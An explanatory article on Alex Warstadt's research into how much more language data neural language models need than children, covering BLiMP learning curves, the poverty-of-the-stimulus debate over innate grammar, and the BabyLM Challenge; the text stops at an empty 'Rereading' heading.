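# Alex Warstadt on the data-efficiency gap between language models and children

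## How much more language models need than children

The data-efficiency gap is the difference between the amount of language a child needs to learn a language and the amount a computer model needs to reach the same ability. Alex Warstadt, a computational linguist at the University of California, San Diego, has built a research programme around it. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at New York University on neural networks as models of human language acquisition, then was a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zürich. He now leads a laboratory that uses machine learning to study how children acquire language and uses linguistics to make models learn from less data. His UC San Diego faculty profile lists among his contributions CoLA and BLiMP, two widely used tests of models' grammar, and the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on a small amount of text.

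A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. Today's models are artificial neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers. They acquire most of their knowledge of language in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. (Some networks, including BERT and RoBERTa, instead fill in words that the trainers have hidden.) An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. This cycle repeats "billions of times", as Warstadt put it in a June 2023 talk, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*. No one supplies rules of grammar, so a model's knowledge of English after pretraining comes from the text and the network's built-in tendencies. Researchers therefore compare the amount of text with the amount of speech a child hears.

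In machine learning, the "state of the art" is the best result so far on a task, normally achieved by a model. In *What Neural Networks Can Teach Us About Language Acquisition*, a talk in Marseille, Warstadt (2022) asked what currently "holds the state-of-the-art in grammar learning" and went on to say, "Humans are data-efficient language learners." His 2023 talk called this contrast "The Data Efficiency Gap". In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) wrote that the most effective models trained on "roughly one thousand times" the language available to a typical child. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a paper on the competition's 2023 round, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) put the difference at "3 or 4 orders of magnitude", or a factor of one thousand to ten thousand.

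### Counting the words

Estimates of how many words children hear come from recordings in homes. Warstadt and Bowman drew on two American studies. Hart and Risley's 1992 study gives 3 to 11 million words a year. A 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues gives about 2 to 7 million, a range that covers one standard deviation on either side of the mean. Both count all the speech around the child, including overheard conversation. If the rate stays constant until age 12, a rough cutoff for language acquisition, the newer study implies 24 to 84 million words and the older one 36 to 132 million. The BabyLM organizers rounded the top of the newer range up to 100 million, which has become the usual figure for the number of words a child hears while growing up. It also appears, for example, in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025).

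The allowance is a generous estimate of what a child hears. A child at the low end of the newer range hears a quarter of it. Children also speak in full sentences long before they are 12, and at the same yearly rates a five-year-old has heard perhaps 10 to 35 million words. But the figures describe American homes and assume that a toddler and a ten-year-old hear the same amount. Warstadt and colleagues noted that the amount of speech addressed directly to children varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. Estimates of this kind can be off by a factor of a few.

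The models' training texts are so large that this uncertainty matters little. Warstadt and Bowman gave figures for four models released between 2018 and 2020. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Warstadt co-authored, added Meta's Llama 3. The last two columns below are calculated by division.

| Model | Training text | Multiple of 100 million words | Years of listening, at 11 to 2 million words a year |
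|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (2018) | 1 billion words | 10 | 90 to 500 |
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion words | 33 | 300 to 1,650 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 30 billion words | 300 | 2,700 to 15,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 200 billion words | 2,000 | 18,000 to 100,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | up to 15 trillion tokens | 150,000 | 1.4 to 7.5 million |

Conversions into human years depend heavily on how many words a person is assumed to hear each year. Warstadt and Bowman equated ELMo's text with about 300 human years and GPT-3's with 20,000. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first fits a child who hears some 3 million words a year and the second a child who hears 10 million. GPT-3's text was 200 times as long as ELMo's, but the years differ by a factor of less than 70. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gave 92,000 years for a human learning at ChatGPT's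 rate, which falls within the range for GPT-3.

The table also shows why the stated ratio has grown. The figure for children has stayed at 100 million words or less since 2022, while developers have trained models on more and more text. "One thousand times" was a fair round figure when GPT-3 was the largest model in the comparison. By the first BabyLM competition, the comparison was with Llama 2, whose developers used trillions of words, and a trillion is four orders of magnitude more than 100 million. With Llama 3, the gap is five orders of magnitude. Its developers used 15 trillion tokens, which is 150,000 times 100 million, but tokens are often only parts of words, and about 17 percent of the text was computer code. Leaving out the code and counting three words for every four tokens, a common rate, lowers the ratio to a little under 100,000. People debating AI progress sometimes put the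 ratio at a million.

The introduction to the BabyLM paper puts the training data of impressive models at "hundreds of times" what a person hears. This seems to clash with the rest of the paper, but the comparison here is with a whole lifetime of listening, which is several times as much as a child hears while growing up.

### What models are given and what they need

All of these ratios measure how much text developers gave their models, not how much the models needed. The abstract of the BabyLM paper says that models "typically require" three or four orders of magnitude more data than children, but the ratios support only the wording in the body of the paper, that models "are typically trained on" that much. Meta did not base its choice of 15 trillion tokens on how much text a model needs to learn English grammar. More text also improves a model's knowledge of the world, other languages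 and programming, so a developer who wants those will keep adding text long after the grammar has stopped improving.

To find out what a model needs, one has to train the same kind of network on increasing amounts of text and see where its score reaches the human level. That takes a test with a human score attached. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built the one that most of this research uses. BLiMP contains 67 types of sentence pairs, 1,000 pairs of each type, sorted into 12 categories of English grammar. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, and only one of them is grammatical:

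- The cats annoy Tim.
- The cats annoys Tim.

The tester computes the probability of each whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to its words, each in light of the words before it:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model passes the pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For RoBERTa, testers hide each word in turn and multiply the probabilities of the hidden words. Guessing would score 50 percent. The method involves no extra training and no questions about grammar, so the model already had any knowledge the test finds after pretraining.

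American adults who judged a sample of the pairs agreed with the intended answer 88.6 percent of the time individually, and the majority vote of twenty judges agreed 96.4 percent of the time. Comparisons with models normally use the lower figure, which describes adults, not children. Software assembled the sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that they show little structural variety and often mean something implausible. Warstadt and colleagues had conceded the implausibility, with "Sam ran around some glaciers" as their example, but answered that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddness cannot explain a difference in probability. That answer is sound, but it doesn't address the lack of variety, which makes a high score on BLiMP weaker evidence about the sentences people actually say.

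### The learning curves

The classic measurement comes from *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), which tested the miniBERTas, twelve small-data versions of RoBERTa. Warstadt and others had trained these from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. The three models at each size were the best of 10 to 25 training runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words. The scores below are percentages of BLiMP pairs passed, averaged over the three models at each miniBERTa size.

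| Category | 1M | 10M | 100M | 1B | 30B | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Determiner-noun agreement (*that chair*) | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Island effects | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
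| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

Most of the overall gain comes early. The best model at 100 million words scored within 9 points of the adults, and 300 times as much text added only 6 points. Warstadt and Bowman later gave a less favorable reading of the same results. They called a category near-human if the model came within two points of the adults or beat them. Of the 12 categories, they counted one as near-human at 10 million words, at most two at 100 million and six at 30 billion. The published scores lead to slightly different counts. Ellipsis, on which adults score only 85.0, already qualifies at 10 million words, while island effects, which Warstadt and Bowman name among the six, are still four points short at 30 billion. By either count, these models fell short of adults in most of the grammar that BLiMP covers when trained on a child's amount of text.

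Models have almost fully learned agreement between a determiner and its noun by 10 million words, but filler-gap dependencies take far longer. In these dependencies, a phrase at the front of the sentence belongs with a verb later on, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?" Island effects are the restrictions on where such a gap may occur. Zhang and colleagues suggested that agreement is learned sooner because it usually holds between words that are close together and appears in almost every sentence, whereas the long-distance constructions are rare. They also wrote that 90 percent of the possible improvement on the long-distance categories comes before 100 million words. This is hard to reconcile with their own scores, which improved more on island effects between 100 million and 30 billion words than over all the text before. Warstadt's description in the 2023 talk, that these dependencies are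 still improving beyond a billion words, fits the scores better.

The size of the gap varies with the grammatical phenomenon, even for one kind of model and one test. Relative to an allowance of 100 million words, there is no gap for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, RoBERTa passed the adult score between 1 billion and 30 billion words, which makes the gap 10-fold to 300-fold. On quantifiers (adults reject "No boy knew at most six guys"), the model was still 17 points behind adults after 30 billion words, so the gap is more than 300-fold, but its full size is unknown.

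Models also need less text to learn grammar than to learn meaning and world knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and found that scores typically rose fastest beyond a billion words and mostly showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion. They suspected that common-sense knowledge was the bottleneck, since people get most of theirs from sources other than language. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern with more realistic training data, transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. Models trained on these transcripts improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

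A model can represent a grammatical property without relying on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt and four co-authors trained the miniBERTas to classify sentences whose labels fit two rules equally well, a linguistic one (such as whether the main verb ends in *-ing*) and a superficial one (such as whether *the* comes before *a*). They then tested which rule each model had learned, using new sentences on which the rules disagreed. Models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the superficial rule, although many of them could learn the linguistic rule when no superficial rule competed with it. The original RoBERTa, pretrained on 30 billion words, was about evenly split between the two. By this measure, models need hundreds of times more words than a child encounters growing up.

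These numbers come from one network trained in one way. Zhang and colleagues pointed to an experiment by Raffel and colleagues in which models that reread about 500 million words many times did roughly as well on understanding tasks as models trained on 34 billion words of fresh text. Better designs have since reduced the data needed for grammar as well. Wilcox and colleagues put the best BabyLM entries, trained on 100 million words, a few points below human performance on grammatical judgments. Papers such as *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* cite the 2020 curves as proof that models cannot match people when given as much language as a child gets, but those curves are an upper bound on the data models need, and that bound has since come down.

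BLiMP's adult score doesn't show how children's learning changes with age. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compares vocabulary growth per word of input and finds that children learn more from the same amount of speech as they grow older. Language models don't, even when trained on speech addressed to children. If that is right, the gap in word learning widens with age. In a newer experiment, Uri Hasson's group at Princeton trained a separate model for each of eight children on audio recordings of the child's first thousand days. Each model received the recordings day by day and in order, with a second pass over each day's material to imitate sleep. But according to Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, a Russian news report on the study, these models built up vocabularies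 of several thousand words at almost exactly the children's pace. Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, as did models without the nightly repetition. The reported results cover sounds and words, so they don't show how much speech such a model would need to learn the long-distance dependencies that RoBERTa learned so slowly.

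## What the gap means for claims about innate grammar

Linguists have argued since the 1960s about whether children are born with knowledge of grammar. Nativists, following Noam Chomsky, hold that children start out with some knowledge specific to language. Empiricists hold that general learning abilities and experience are enough. Neural networks are relevant to this debate because they learn grammar without built-in rules. But they are usually trained on far more words than any child hears, which makes them weaker evidence about how children learn.

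### The poverty of the stimulus

The main nativist argument is known as the poverty of the stimulus. It holds that children's input is too thin to teach some rule that all of them nevertheless learn, so part of the knowledge must be innate. The standard example is the way English speakers turn statements into questions. They move an auxiliary verb (a word such as *has*, *is* or *does*) in front of the subject, so that "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" A sentence with two auxiliaries requires a choice between them. Warstadt uses this example in his talks:

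*The man who has gone has seen the cat.*

- A linear rule moves the first auxiliary: *Has the man who gone has seen the cat?*
- A structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause: *Has the man who has gone seen the cat?*

The first *has* belongs to the clause *who has gone*, which is part of the subject, and moving it ruins that clause. All English-speaking adults follow the structural rule. Warstadt cites a 1987 experiment by Crain and Nakayama as evidence that children never consider the linear rule.

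Yet both rules fit nearly every question a child hears. Only a question with a second auxiliary inside its subject shows that the linear rule is wrong. Warstadt's 2022 dissertation, *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, reviews the attempts to count such questions. In 2002, Pullum and Scholz estimated that they make up about 1 percent of questions. Legate and Yang replied the same year with an estimate of 0.07 percent, and argued that this is too little for an unbiased learner if such a learner needs similar amounts of evidence for similar choices. They compared it with two other points of grammar that children master at about the same age, three years and two months, for which direct evidence has a frequency of 1.2 percent.

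Empiricists reply that these counts leave out indirect evidence, meaning sentences that favor the structural rule without being examples of the disputed type of question. In "The man who saw the cats is here", the verb agrees with *man*, not with the nearer noun *cats*. A child who has worked out from thousands of such sentences that grammar operates on phrases may never try a rule that counts auxiliaries from the left. Counting sentences cannot settle the matter, because ordinary speech contains at least a little direct evidence. To test whether indirect evidence is enough, researchers must remove the direct evidence, which they can do for a network but may not do for a child.

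### When a model's result applies to people

Warstadt and Bowman set out when results from a model learner, a network trained to study how people learn language, apply to people. They divided any case of learning into the environment and the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to choose one generalization over another when the data allow both. An advantage is anything in the environment or the bias that makes learning more likely to succeed. In a deprivation experiment, also called an ablation, the experimenter removes one advantage, trains the network and tests whether it still learns the rule being studied.

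If the network learns the rule, then the rule can be learned without what the experimenter removed, at least by that network. The result also applies to children if the network had no other advantage over them. A network trained on a thousand times as many words as a child hears did have another advantage, since the extra words may have made up for what the experimenter removed.

If the network fails, the missing ingredient may be to blame, but so may anything else that children have and the network did not. The failure carries over only if the network had every advantage that children have. Warstadt and Bowman treated both conditions as ideals. An experiment that comes closer to meeting them gives stronger evidence, and one that falls short can still add to the case. Their list of advantages shows how far typical models are from either ideal:

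| | Advantages of people | Advantages of models |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment | Sight and other senses; interaction with other speakers; interaction with the world; the melody and rhythm of speech | Quantity of text; edited writing; punctuation |
| Innate | Number of parameters (adjustable connections); general learning biases; language-specific bias (?) | Numerical precision; working memory |

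The question mark is theirs, since whether people have a language-specific bias is the point in dispute.

Experimenters can limit a network's training text to 100 million words much more easily than they can give it a child's experiences. They can therefore nearly meet the condition for drawing conclusions from a network's success, but not the condition for drawing conclusions from its failure. For this practical reason, Warstadt and Bowman concluded that such experiments are best suited to "supporting empiricist claims and refuting nativist claims".

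The innate side of the table is harder to control. Warstadt and Bowman defined a learner's innate advantage as the total probability of the environments in which it arrives at an acceptable grammar:

A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e for which L(e) belongs to H\*

A learner L's advantage is the share of children's environments e in which the grammar it settles on, L(e), belongs to H\*, the set of grammars that would pass for a native speaker's. Suppose that 60 percent of children hear no counterexamples to the linear rule, 30 percent hear a few and 10 percent hear many. A learner with a built-in preference for structure learns the correct rule in every case, so its advantage is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. A learner that needs a few counterexamples scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and one that needs many scores 0.1. If 60 percent of children heard many counterexamples and only 10 percent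 heard none, the learner that needs a few would score 0.9, almost as much as the one with the built-in preference. Learners' advantages can therefore be compared only over the same range of environments.

No one can compute this number for people, because that would require knowing what children would learn in each environment, including the deprived one. If we knew that, we would have little need for the network. Warstadt and Bowman relied instead on indirect evidence. Untrained networks show no consistent preference for structural rules, and the same designs work well on data other than language. The two researchers judged that a newborn is more disposed to find the right grammar than an untrained network is, but they did not claim to have proved it.

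Marco Baroni, in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021), disputes the use of networks as blank slates. Warstadt and Bowman took his objection to be that networks' own biases are too strong. They replied that a blank slate is impossible, because a learner with no bias could not generalize at all, and also unnecessary. Empiricists claim that people need no *language-specific* bias, so a network can support their claim even if it has general biases, provided these are no stronger than a person's. This is a valid reply to the objection, but it makes the argument depend more on comparing the strength of networks' and people's biases, which no one can yet measure.

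### Success with too much text

In the 2023 paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language", the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models master syntax without any innate grammar, which is impossible according to Chomsky's theory.

By Warstadt and Bowman's conditions, the success of large language models doesn't show that children can learn grammar without innate knowledge of it, because the models had thousands of times a child's input. The amount of data was part of the nativist argument from the start. Chomsky appeals to the "narrowly limited extent of the available data" in the 1965 passage that Warstadt shows in his talks. Large models refute a stronger claim, that no statistical learner could acquire syntactic rules from any amount of text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls them an "empiricist existence proof"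 in this sense, and leaves open whether such learners can match children's efficiency on the same kind of input.

Piantadosi acknowledged the difference in data. He replied that models use most of the text to learn about the world, and cited Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks encode most grammatical features after 10 to 100 million words. But a network that encodes a feature doesn't necessarily use it, and at 100 million words the same networks still scored below adults on BLiMP. If he is right, it should be possible to show it with networks trained on a child's amount of text, but the fluency of a much larger model isn't evidence for or against his reply.

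If a network met every condition of a fair experiment and succeeded, that would remove a reason for believing in innate grammar, but it would not show that children lack it. Warstadt and Bowman conceded that "something which is learnable may nevertheless be innate", since an individual born with crucial knowledge has a head start over one who must acquire it.

### Failure with too little else

Warstadt and Bowman also argued that the poor scores of networks trained on 100 million words do not support nativism. The networks received as much language as a child does, but no visual input, physical experience or conversation. They said researchers should try supplying images and interaction before concluding that learners need more built-in grammar.

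How well this excuses a network's failure depends on what the network is missing. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, point out that blind children acquire language. Lack of sight alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a network fails. But blind children do handle objects and talk with people, so a lack of interaction could still explain it.

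The most careful nativist argument from language models' failures is a 2024 paper on the poverty of the stimulus by Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir. They tested constructions in which a question word goes with two gaps, such as "Which report did Kim file without reading?", where the report is both what Kim filed and what Kim did not read. English normally forbids a gap inside a phrase like *without reading*, but the first gap makes the second acceptable. Networks trained on roughly a child's amount of text did not master these patterns. One improved considerably when the experimenters added artificial examples to its training text. That network was evidently able to learn the pattern, which suggests that ordinary text had too few examples for it.

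If a network fails to learn a grammatical rule from as much language as a child hears but learns it from more, the smaller input was too poor for that network. This is stronger evidence than failure alone, because it points to the input as the cause. Children must have something the network lacks, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is innate grammar, a better general learning method or the help of other people.

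Katzir has also argued, in reply to Piantadosi, that models miss basic facts of grammar even when trained on much more text than a child encounters, and that a bigger GPT would not change the conclusion. Under Warstadt and Bowman's conditions, a failure counts for more if the model had extra text, because lack of text can't explain it. But Katzir's examples came from GPT-4 in April 2023. Yang and colleagues have since tested GPT-5.4 on nine types of sentence pairs from the poverty-of-the-stimulus literature, and it scored over 90 percent on every type. The nine include the two-auxiliary questions and several kinds of forbidden gap, so it is no longer true that models fail on those however much text they are trained on. The test did not cover the double gaps.

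### Removing the direct evidence

Warstadt's dissertation contains an experiment that no one could do on children. With Yian Zhang, Haau-Sing Li and Samuel Bowman, Warstadt used a parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure, to delete the sentences that show which auxiliary moves. The filter removed any sentence that seemed to contain inversion with a second auxiliary or an embedded clause. In a hand-checked sample, it caught 99 percent of this direct evidence. About half of the sentences it deleted did not show which auxiliary moves, but the deletions came to only 1.7 percent of the written text, and the team replaced them with other filtered text.

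They then trained 48 RoBERTa models from scratch, three for each combination of source (written text or film and television subtitles), filtering (filtered or unfiltered) and size (1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words). Filtering did not change the models' BLiMP scores, so any effect it had on questions would not come from general damage to their grammar.

The questions came in eight types. In four, both rules give the right sentence, and in the other four only the structural rule does. For comparison, Warstadt tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it and can represent neither rule. On the classic examples, networks trained on at least 10 million words beat the 5-gram model, with or without filtering. But in many of those examples, the ungrammatical version includes an unlikely pair of neighboring words, such as *that playing*, so a learner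 can reject it without knowing anything about clauses.

In the pairs without this giveaway, the networks trained on 100 million words or more did very well where both rules agree, but often did worse than the 5-gram model where only the structural rule works. Warstadt took this as a sign that the networks use a mixture of shortcuts, including the linear rule.

In the 2023 talk, Warstadt described the effect of filtering as slight and confined to written text. His answer to whether indirect evidence is enough to acquire the structural rule was "Yes, but only in the best case." In an earlier talk, he reported that this best-case success held across all the test types for written text. He left open in both talks whether the success is reproducible and whether a model could repeat it with no more words than a child hears.

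The results also leave open how much the direct evidence that got past the filter mattered. The dissertation estimates that 100 million words of filtered text still held about 100 counterexamples to the linear rule, based on two such sentences in the hand-checked sample. One of the few sentences the filter missed, which begins "would those of you who have not responded", is a counterexample. The filter may therefore miss a larger share of the sentences that matter most than its overall rate suggests. The experiment helps the empiricist by showing that a network can get the rule right after losing nearly all the direct evidence, but most of these networks did not, so it does not show that networks do so reliably.

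### Where a preference for structure could come from

A nativist can grant that text contains indirect evidence and still ask why a learner would look for structure in it. *Learning Which Features Matter*, the study in which RoBERTas trained on little data mostly followed surface rules, offers the empiricist answer that a learner can acquire a preference for structure from language. Its test set, MSGS, pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. One task, for example, pairs whether a sentence contains an adjective with whether it is longer than a set number of words. Warstadt and his co-authors scored each model on examples where the two rules give different answers, from +1 for always following the linguistic rule to −1 for always following the surface rule.

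The preference for linguistic rules grew steadily with pretraining. This was clearer in a second experiment, in which the researchers replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the ambiguous examples with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to that rule, and the original RoBERTa needed few or none.

This result supports the empiricist view in principle, since a bias that looks innate in an adult learner may have come from experience. But the amount of data involved favors the nativist view. RoBERTa without hints still had no consistent preference for structural generalizations after 30 billion words, while children seem to prefer them before they start school. However, the networks learned from text alone, so this failure, too, may reflect their limited input rather than the lack of an innate bias.

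### Newer tests at a child's scale

Yang and colleagues tested several disputed rules together on networks trained on 10 to 100 million words. At the three smaller sizes, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. Besides questions and island constraints, they tested binding, which allows "The boy said the girl likes herself" but not "himself", and the *wanna* rule, which allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" The scores below are percentages of pairs passed, where chance is 50. The text for the 10- and 50-million-word models contained no direct evidence for the rules, as far as the filter could detect.

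| Rule | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M (unfiltered) | 5-gram model, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island constraints | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 |

The transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, scored above chance on all four rules after 10 million words. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to such generalizations. The scores for islands support this conclusion, but those for questions don't. On questions, the 5-gram model, which doesn't represent clauses, beat the transformer at every training size, and the transformer's score fell to chance as its training text grew. On *wanna*, the two models scored the same at 10 million words. Scoring above chance is weak evidence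 that a model has learned a structural rule when a model that doesn't represent structure can score as well.

Children learn faster than the models. In the studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on questions rises from 38 percent before about age four and a half to 80 percent by age six, and on binding from 57.5 to 89.4 percent. Those studies had children speak or act out sentences, so their figures can't be compared directly with the models', but the difference in direction between children and models on questions is still hard to dismiss.

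The team also tried building in helpful biases, including practice on nested brackets, attention guided by sentence structure, and a short memory that lengthens during training. These mostly raised scores on general grammar tests such as BLiMP, but each helped with only some of the disputed rules. In an earlier draft, in *Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?*, Yang describes the aim as refining the scope of the poverty-of-the-stimulus hypothesis, not refuting it. The results fit that aim, since they narrow the nativist case on islands but leave it intact on the question rule that made the argument famous.

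### Languages that people rarely speak

Nativists' second argument is based on similarities among the world's languages. Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, overwhelmingly put prepositions before nouns, while languages that put the verb last, like Japanese, tend to put postpositions after them. An innate bias could explain such patterns. Chomsky and two co-authors argued in 2023 that language models reveal little about human language because they learn impossible languages as readily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that models have trouble learning impossible languages, such as ones with rules that reverse or count words.

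Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) studied languages that are merely unusual in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* Warstadt conceived the design and supervised the work. The team took 100 million words each of English and Japanese Wikipedia and made five altered versions of each, breaking a different word-order pattern in each version. In one English version, for example, "in the house" became "the house in". They trained two kinds of model on the original and altered text. In all ten cases, models of the real language were better over the course of training at choosing the right order for the altered phrases. By the end of training, though, models of nine of the ten altered languages predicted text about as well as models of the originals.

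Xu and colleagues argue that transformers have no language-specific bias, since they also work on images and proteins. If transformers nevertheless favor common word orders, a similar preference in people need not be specific to language either. This modestly supports the empiricist view of where word-order patterns come from, but it isn't evidence about how much input a child needs.

Mistakes by the rewriting software weaken this argument, and the authors accept that the resulting noise in the altered text could explain some or all of the slower learning. The premise about transformers is also open to doubt. Engineers first built them for translation and kept them because they handled language well, so their general-purpose biases may suit language better than those of an arbitrary learner.

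## Training models on a child's amount of text

To test fairly what children can learn without innate grammar, researchers need a network that learns well from no more language than a child hears. In 2022, few were trying to build one. In *Call for Papers* (2023), Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues wrote that developers had put huge effort into training on ever more text, but that there had been "almost no progress" in training at a human scale. They announced the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words.

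### Three aims

In *Training sample efficient language models on developmentally plausible corpora*, Warstadt says the competition aims to produce pretraining methods that need less data, better models of how people learn language, and pretraining research that a small academic group can afford. The limit on words serves all three aims because it removes the models' largest advantage over children and makes training cheap enough for engineers to try many designs before they scale one up. Warstadt and colleagues mention anecdotes that the share of words hidden during BERT's training was badly tuned for years, although hundreds or even thousands of papers used the same recipe.

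The engineering and scientific aims conflict over how to pick a winner. An engineer wants the highest score, however the model gets it. A scientist also cares about the method, because a method that no child could use explains little about children. Steuer and colleagues, who won an award in the first round, found that models with higher test scores were no better at predicting how much effort people put into processing language. Failures are also more useful to the scientist, because they can show where models and children differ.

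### Rules and tests

The competition's two main tracks are *Strict*, which allows 100 million words, and *Strict-Small*, which allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In 2023, entrants to both had to use text that the organizers supplied. About 56 percent of it was transcribed or scripted speech, but film subtitles made up 31 percent and speech addressed to children only 5 percent. A third track, *Loose*, also allowed unlimited data other than language, such as images or music.

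In 2024 the organizers replaced *Loose* with a track for images and text. They also raised the share of conversations with children in the supplied text to 29 percent and let entrants bring their own text. Some brought stories or paraphrases written by GPT-4. Those words count toward the limit, but the far more numerous words GPT-4 was trained on do not. The organizers added a track for learning through interaction in 2025 and one for English, Dutch and Chinese in 2026. The text for the 2026 track comes from BabyBabelLM, a collection covering more than 45 languages, with 100 million, 10 million or 1 million words for each. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that the Dutch part contains very little transcribed speech, and that researchers have not agreed on what a realistic mixture would be.

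Entries are scored on BLiMP, on a supplement covering questions and dialogue, and on language-understanding tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, for which the models receive some extra training. The 2023 round also used MSGS, the test of whether a model prefers linguistic or surface rules. The 2024 round replaced MSGS with EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge.

### The first two rounds

The 2023 round drew 31 teams and 162 models. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both main tracks. It is based on LTG-BERT, a version of BERT that combines several published improvements. Like other transformers, ELC-BERT processes text in a stack of layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer receives. ELC-BERT instead learns how much weight each layer gives to the output of every earlier layer.

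Charpentier and Samuel won both tracks again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, as Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. GPT-BERT combines the two main ways of training a language model, predicting the next word (as GPT does) and filling in hidden words (as BERT does). A BERT-style model normally predicts a hidden word at that word's position. Charpentier and Samuel moved the prediction one position to the left, where a GPT-style model predicts the same word, so that one network could be trained on both tasks. They found that a mix of one part next-word prediction to seven parts filling in hidden words worked well.

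The table gives percentage scores from the two rounds. The organizers left out test items with words that are very rare in the training text, so the BLiMP figures differ slightly from those for the full test.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (best 2023 baseline) | 100M words | 75 | 68 | 70 |
| ELC-BERT | 10M words | 80 | 67 | 74 |
| ELC-BERT | 100M words | 85 | 77 | 78 |
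| GPT-BERT | 10M words | 81.2 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-BERT | 100M words | 86.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa | 30B words | 87 | 76 | 79 |
| Llama 2 | 2T tokens | 84 | 75 | 84 |

On BLiMP, both winners score within two points of the original RoBERTa, which was trained on 30 billion words, about 300 times as much text. GPT-BERT scores 2.5 points below individual adults, who score 88.6. A model therefore needs at most about 100 million words to learn this level of grammar.

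The abstract of the 2023 findings makes the stronger claim that the winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. ELC-BERT did beat Llama 2 on the total score, by 0.74 to 0.71, but Llama 2 would have been narrowly ahead without MSGS, which made up a fifth of the total. ELC-BERT averaged +0.47 on MSGS, where +1 means always following the linguistic rule. That score may overstate the advance on Warstadt's earlier RoBERTas, which needed more than a billion words to average above zero. The plain baseline trained on 10 million words also averaged above zero, at +0.10, which suggests that the competition's version of the test was more lenient.

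The most popular idea was curriculum learning, in which the model receives easy text first and harder text later, roughly as a child does. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried some form of it, ordering sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, or gradually expanding the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. One team tested a range of curricula against careful controls and won an award for showing that none helped consistently. In 2024, models trained with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower on average than other entries, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with built-in linguistic biases scored 7.3 points lower. Teams chose their own methods, so these averages are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

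Knowledge of the world hardly improved either. On EWoK, where guessing scores 50 percent, most 2024 entries scored close to that, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the knowledge, or that current networks learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and people.

### Rereading

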